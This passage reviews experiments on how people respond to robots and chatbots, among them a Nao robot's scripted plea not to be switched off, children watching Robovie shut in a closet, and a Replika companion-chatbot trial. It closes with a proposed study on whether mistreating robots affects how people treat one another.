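Juchniewicz mentions soldiers who risked their lives to rescue a robot. Carpenter's interviewees reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions, and one said that the army uses robots because "they're expendable", which is nearly the opposite of the solidarity Gertz describes. Yet in PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, Carpenter warns that emotional attachment will affect an operator's decisions. Her interviews don't show this, but they don't rule it out either,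 because the interviewees were describing their own conduct from memory and their profession trains people to set their emotions aside during a mission.

### A robot that asks to stay on

An experimenter can watch what people do instead of asking them to remember it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues analysed the behaviour of 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose Nao's lines from a script. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others. A voice on a loudspeaker then told each participant they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half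 the sessions, Nao begged them not to and said it was scared "that it will not brighten up again".

When Nao objected to being switched off, 30 of 43 people still tried to switch it off, and 13 left it on. When it said nothing, only 1 of 42 left it on. Among those who did switch it off, people who had heard the objection waited about twice as long on average. Horstmann and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, so the objection probably caused these differences.

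Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. The other reasons were having a free choice (three people), wondering whether Nao would carry on interacting (two), fear of doing something wrong (two), and surprise (one).

Surprise may explain a good deal of the hesitation. People whose Nao had been businesslike until it objected waited longest, more than twice as long as people who heard the same plea from the chatty Nao. If people hesitated because they saw the robot as a companion, the chatty one should have delayed them longer. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden show of fear clashed with people's impression of the robot as a machine, so they needed time to make sense of it. The chatty manner made people like Nao more, and liking it more was associated with more stress afterwards, but the chatty manner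 had no significant effect on whether they switched it off.

Obedience could have led participants either to switch the robot off or to leave it on. Their ratings of whether the announcement sounded like a request or a free choice averaged near the middle of the scale, so some of them probably thought the experimenter wanted the robot off. They may have felt more for Nao than their conduct suggests. People who left it on may just have been obeying Nao, which spoke last. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. The participants were uncomfortable, but with an experimenter urging them on, all of them gave the robot the maximum shock.

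A useful comparison would have been a Nao that calmly warned people it was still saving their data. The warning would have been believable because participants had just heard that the data needed saving. If as many people had left that robot on, the original robot's apparent fear would have made no difference. The experiment shows that an emotional objection affects some people, but not how much of the effect comes from the emotion.

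### Children who saw a robot put in a closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) studied 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie said this was unfair and that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but the experimenter put it in anyway. Each child then had an interview of about 50 minutes.

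In the interviews, 54% of the children said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet, while 98% said this about a person and none said it about a broom. Kahn and colleagues counted an answer as a moral judgement only if the child said that the act was wrong, that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and that it was wrong for a reason such as fairness or harm. By this stricter test, 31% of the children made a moral judgement about Robovie, compared with 74% about a person.

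Most of the children (77%) said Robovie could be their friend, but only 14% thought a person couldn't own it and 11% thought a person couldn't sell it. The 15-year-olds, the oldest group, were more sceptical, and 37% of them objected to Robovie being put in the closet.

Politeness may account for some of the answers. Robovie complimented each child on their "orange" shoes when the shoes were a different color. Most children (58%) didn't correct it, and over a third of those later said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. Children who are polite to a robot may also give an adult the answer that seems kinder. They had also seen the interviewer treat Robovie as someone worth arguing with, when she disputed where a coral came from and then admitted that Robovie was right. Hardly any of the children spoke up while the other experimenter was putting Robovie away. They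 may have stayed silent out of obedience to an adult, but their objections came later, when objecting carried no risk.

Another possibility is that the children were pretending, as people do when they talk about a character in a play. Kahn and colleagues doubt this because the children kept to their views through a long interview that sometimes challenged them. They also cite a study by Rachel Severson, one of their co-authors, who asked children whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Those children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the dinosaur.

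If the children were sincere, many of them were relying on false beliefs. Sixty percent said Robovie had feelings, and 81% rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was controlling it, though a person was. A child who thinks it wrong to shut a frightened creature in a dark closet is right about that, and her only mistake is thinking Robovie can be frightened. The experimenters had given her good reason to think so. She is offering Robovie the concern that would fit a being with a mind, so her response is not a case of thin recognition.

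Eight children might be an exception. They scored high on the questions about Robovie's moral standing but fairly low on those about its mental states and its capacity for friendship. Perhaps they thought people should treat a robot well whether or not it has a mind. But some answers to the moral questions have other possible explanations, since someone might object to crushing a working robot because it is wasteful. Eight children are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

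Kahn and colleagues had no group in which Robovie went into the closet quietly, so they can't say how much its protests affected the children's judgements. Nao's effect on the students suggests that the protests may have mattered a good deal.

### Whether people feel recognized by machines

More than half of the children said they might go to Robovie for comfort if they were sad (55%) and could trust it with a secret (57%). This is some evidence that they expected a response from it, but a child can also take comfort from a toy rabbit or confide in a diary. To feel recognized, she has to think the robot's response is about her and comes from something whose view of her counts. The questions didn't cover this.

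In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) examined whether seeing a machine as humanlike is associated with benefiting from its company. They randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished.

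In the chatbot group, people who attributed more consciousness, agency and other human qualities to Replika also reported that it had helped their relationships with family and friends more. By day 21 the correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. This fits the idea that a machine's attention means more to people who think there is a mind behind it. But Guingrich and Graziano didn't assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so enjoying the chats may instead have led people to see it that way.

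Some word game players attributed mental states to the games, and those who did so more strongly also tended to report that the games had a larger effect on their social lives, whether good or bad. The correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.52 in the chatbot group. Nobody thinks Wordle offers recognition, so part of the pattern may also come from people who give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about. None of the study's main scales measured whether people felt recognized.

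Researchers could test this directly by sending all participants the same reply to something personal they had written, and telling half that a person wrote it and the other half that a program did. If the second group felt less recognized, believing that the reply came from a mind would be part of the cause. This would be evidence about whether participants felt recognized, not whether anyone had recognized them, since people can have the feeling without being recognized, just as a forged letter can make someone feel loved.

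### From machines to people

The comparison between the two groups is better evidence about carry-over, because people were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness, in social health (for example, whether people felt they belonged in their community) or in the reported effects on their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, averaging about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale, but by day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The chats may have given people a taste for company or left them wanting more than they got, and we can't tell which from the scores.

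This null result should reassure people who worry that a few minutes a day with a chatbot will quickly damage their friendships. It is less reassuring about small effects, because a study with fewer than 80 people per group will often miss differences smaller than about half a standard deviation. It also provides little evidence about heavy use over several years.

Guingrich and Graziano's study also does not test the argument that Darling and others take from Kant, which is about mistreatment. Participants were told to chat with Replika as they liked, and talking about one's day does not give a person practice in treating others with contempt. The study also measured how participants felt about their own social lives, so someone who had become ruder to waiters might score the same as before.

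Guingrich and Graziano report an earlier experiment by Kim and McGill (2023) that did measure attitudes toward the treatment of other people. Participants who watched a video of a robot dancing were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than those who watched a robot moving objects. Neither group had mistreated a robot, so this isn't evidence for the Kantian argument either. If anything, it suggests a different danger, that seeing machines as more human may lead people to see humans as more like machines. But the experiment measured responses after only one video, so it doesn't show that a lasting habit formed.

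Other researchers have raised the possibility of carry-over without measuring it. Kahn and colleagues think it would be "a lot to hope for" that children could mistreat lifelike robots with no effect on how they treat people. They cite research on violent television and video games, which is at best indirect evidence about robots. *It was Tragic* (2025), a paper about a robot's shutdown, raises the concern that insensitive robot design may affect how people later deal with robots and one another.

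Some indirect duties don't depend on carry-over, such as the duty not to smash a robot seal in front of a care-home resident who thinks it is alive. Studies like Kahn and colleagues' show how easily a scripted voice can produce that kind of belief.

These findings can't show that Robovie is owed anything, because the children's reactions didn't affect whether the robot was frightened. If a robot could be frightened, shutting it in a dark closet might wrong it even if all 90 children had laughed.

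### How to test carry-over

Researchers could hardly ask volunteers to abuse a robot every day for months, and comparing people who already do so with people who don't would show only a correlation. It would be better to vary the machine. A study could give each household, at random, one of three devices that all do the same jobs:

- a lifelike robot that obeys every command, however rudely someone gives it
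- the same robot, programmed to ignore insults until the speaker rephrases the request
- a plain loudspeaker that obeys every command.

The households would keep their devices for six months. Before and after, each adult would do a task with an actor posing as a slow, clumsy stranger, without knowing that the researchers were interested in their manners. Raters who didn't know which device anyone had would judge the recordings. The researchers would repeat the task six months after collecting the devices, to see whether any effect lasted, and would try to include people who had stopped using them. They would need about 400 adults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and somewhat more if several came from the same household.

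The loudspeaker is important for interpreting the results. If the owners of the robot that ignores insults ended up more polite than the owners of the obedient one, the obedient robot might have made people ruder, as Cappuccio and colleagues fear, or the other robot might only have made its owners more polite. The first explanation would be more likely if the obedient robot's owners were also ruder than the people with loudspeakers, and that result would provide some of the evidence required to support the Kantian argument. If the obedient robot's owners behaved like the people with loudspeakers, even in a study of this size, anyone who wanted a law against abusing robots would do better to appeal to the distress of the people who have to watch.
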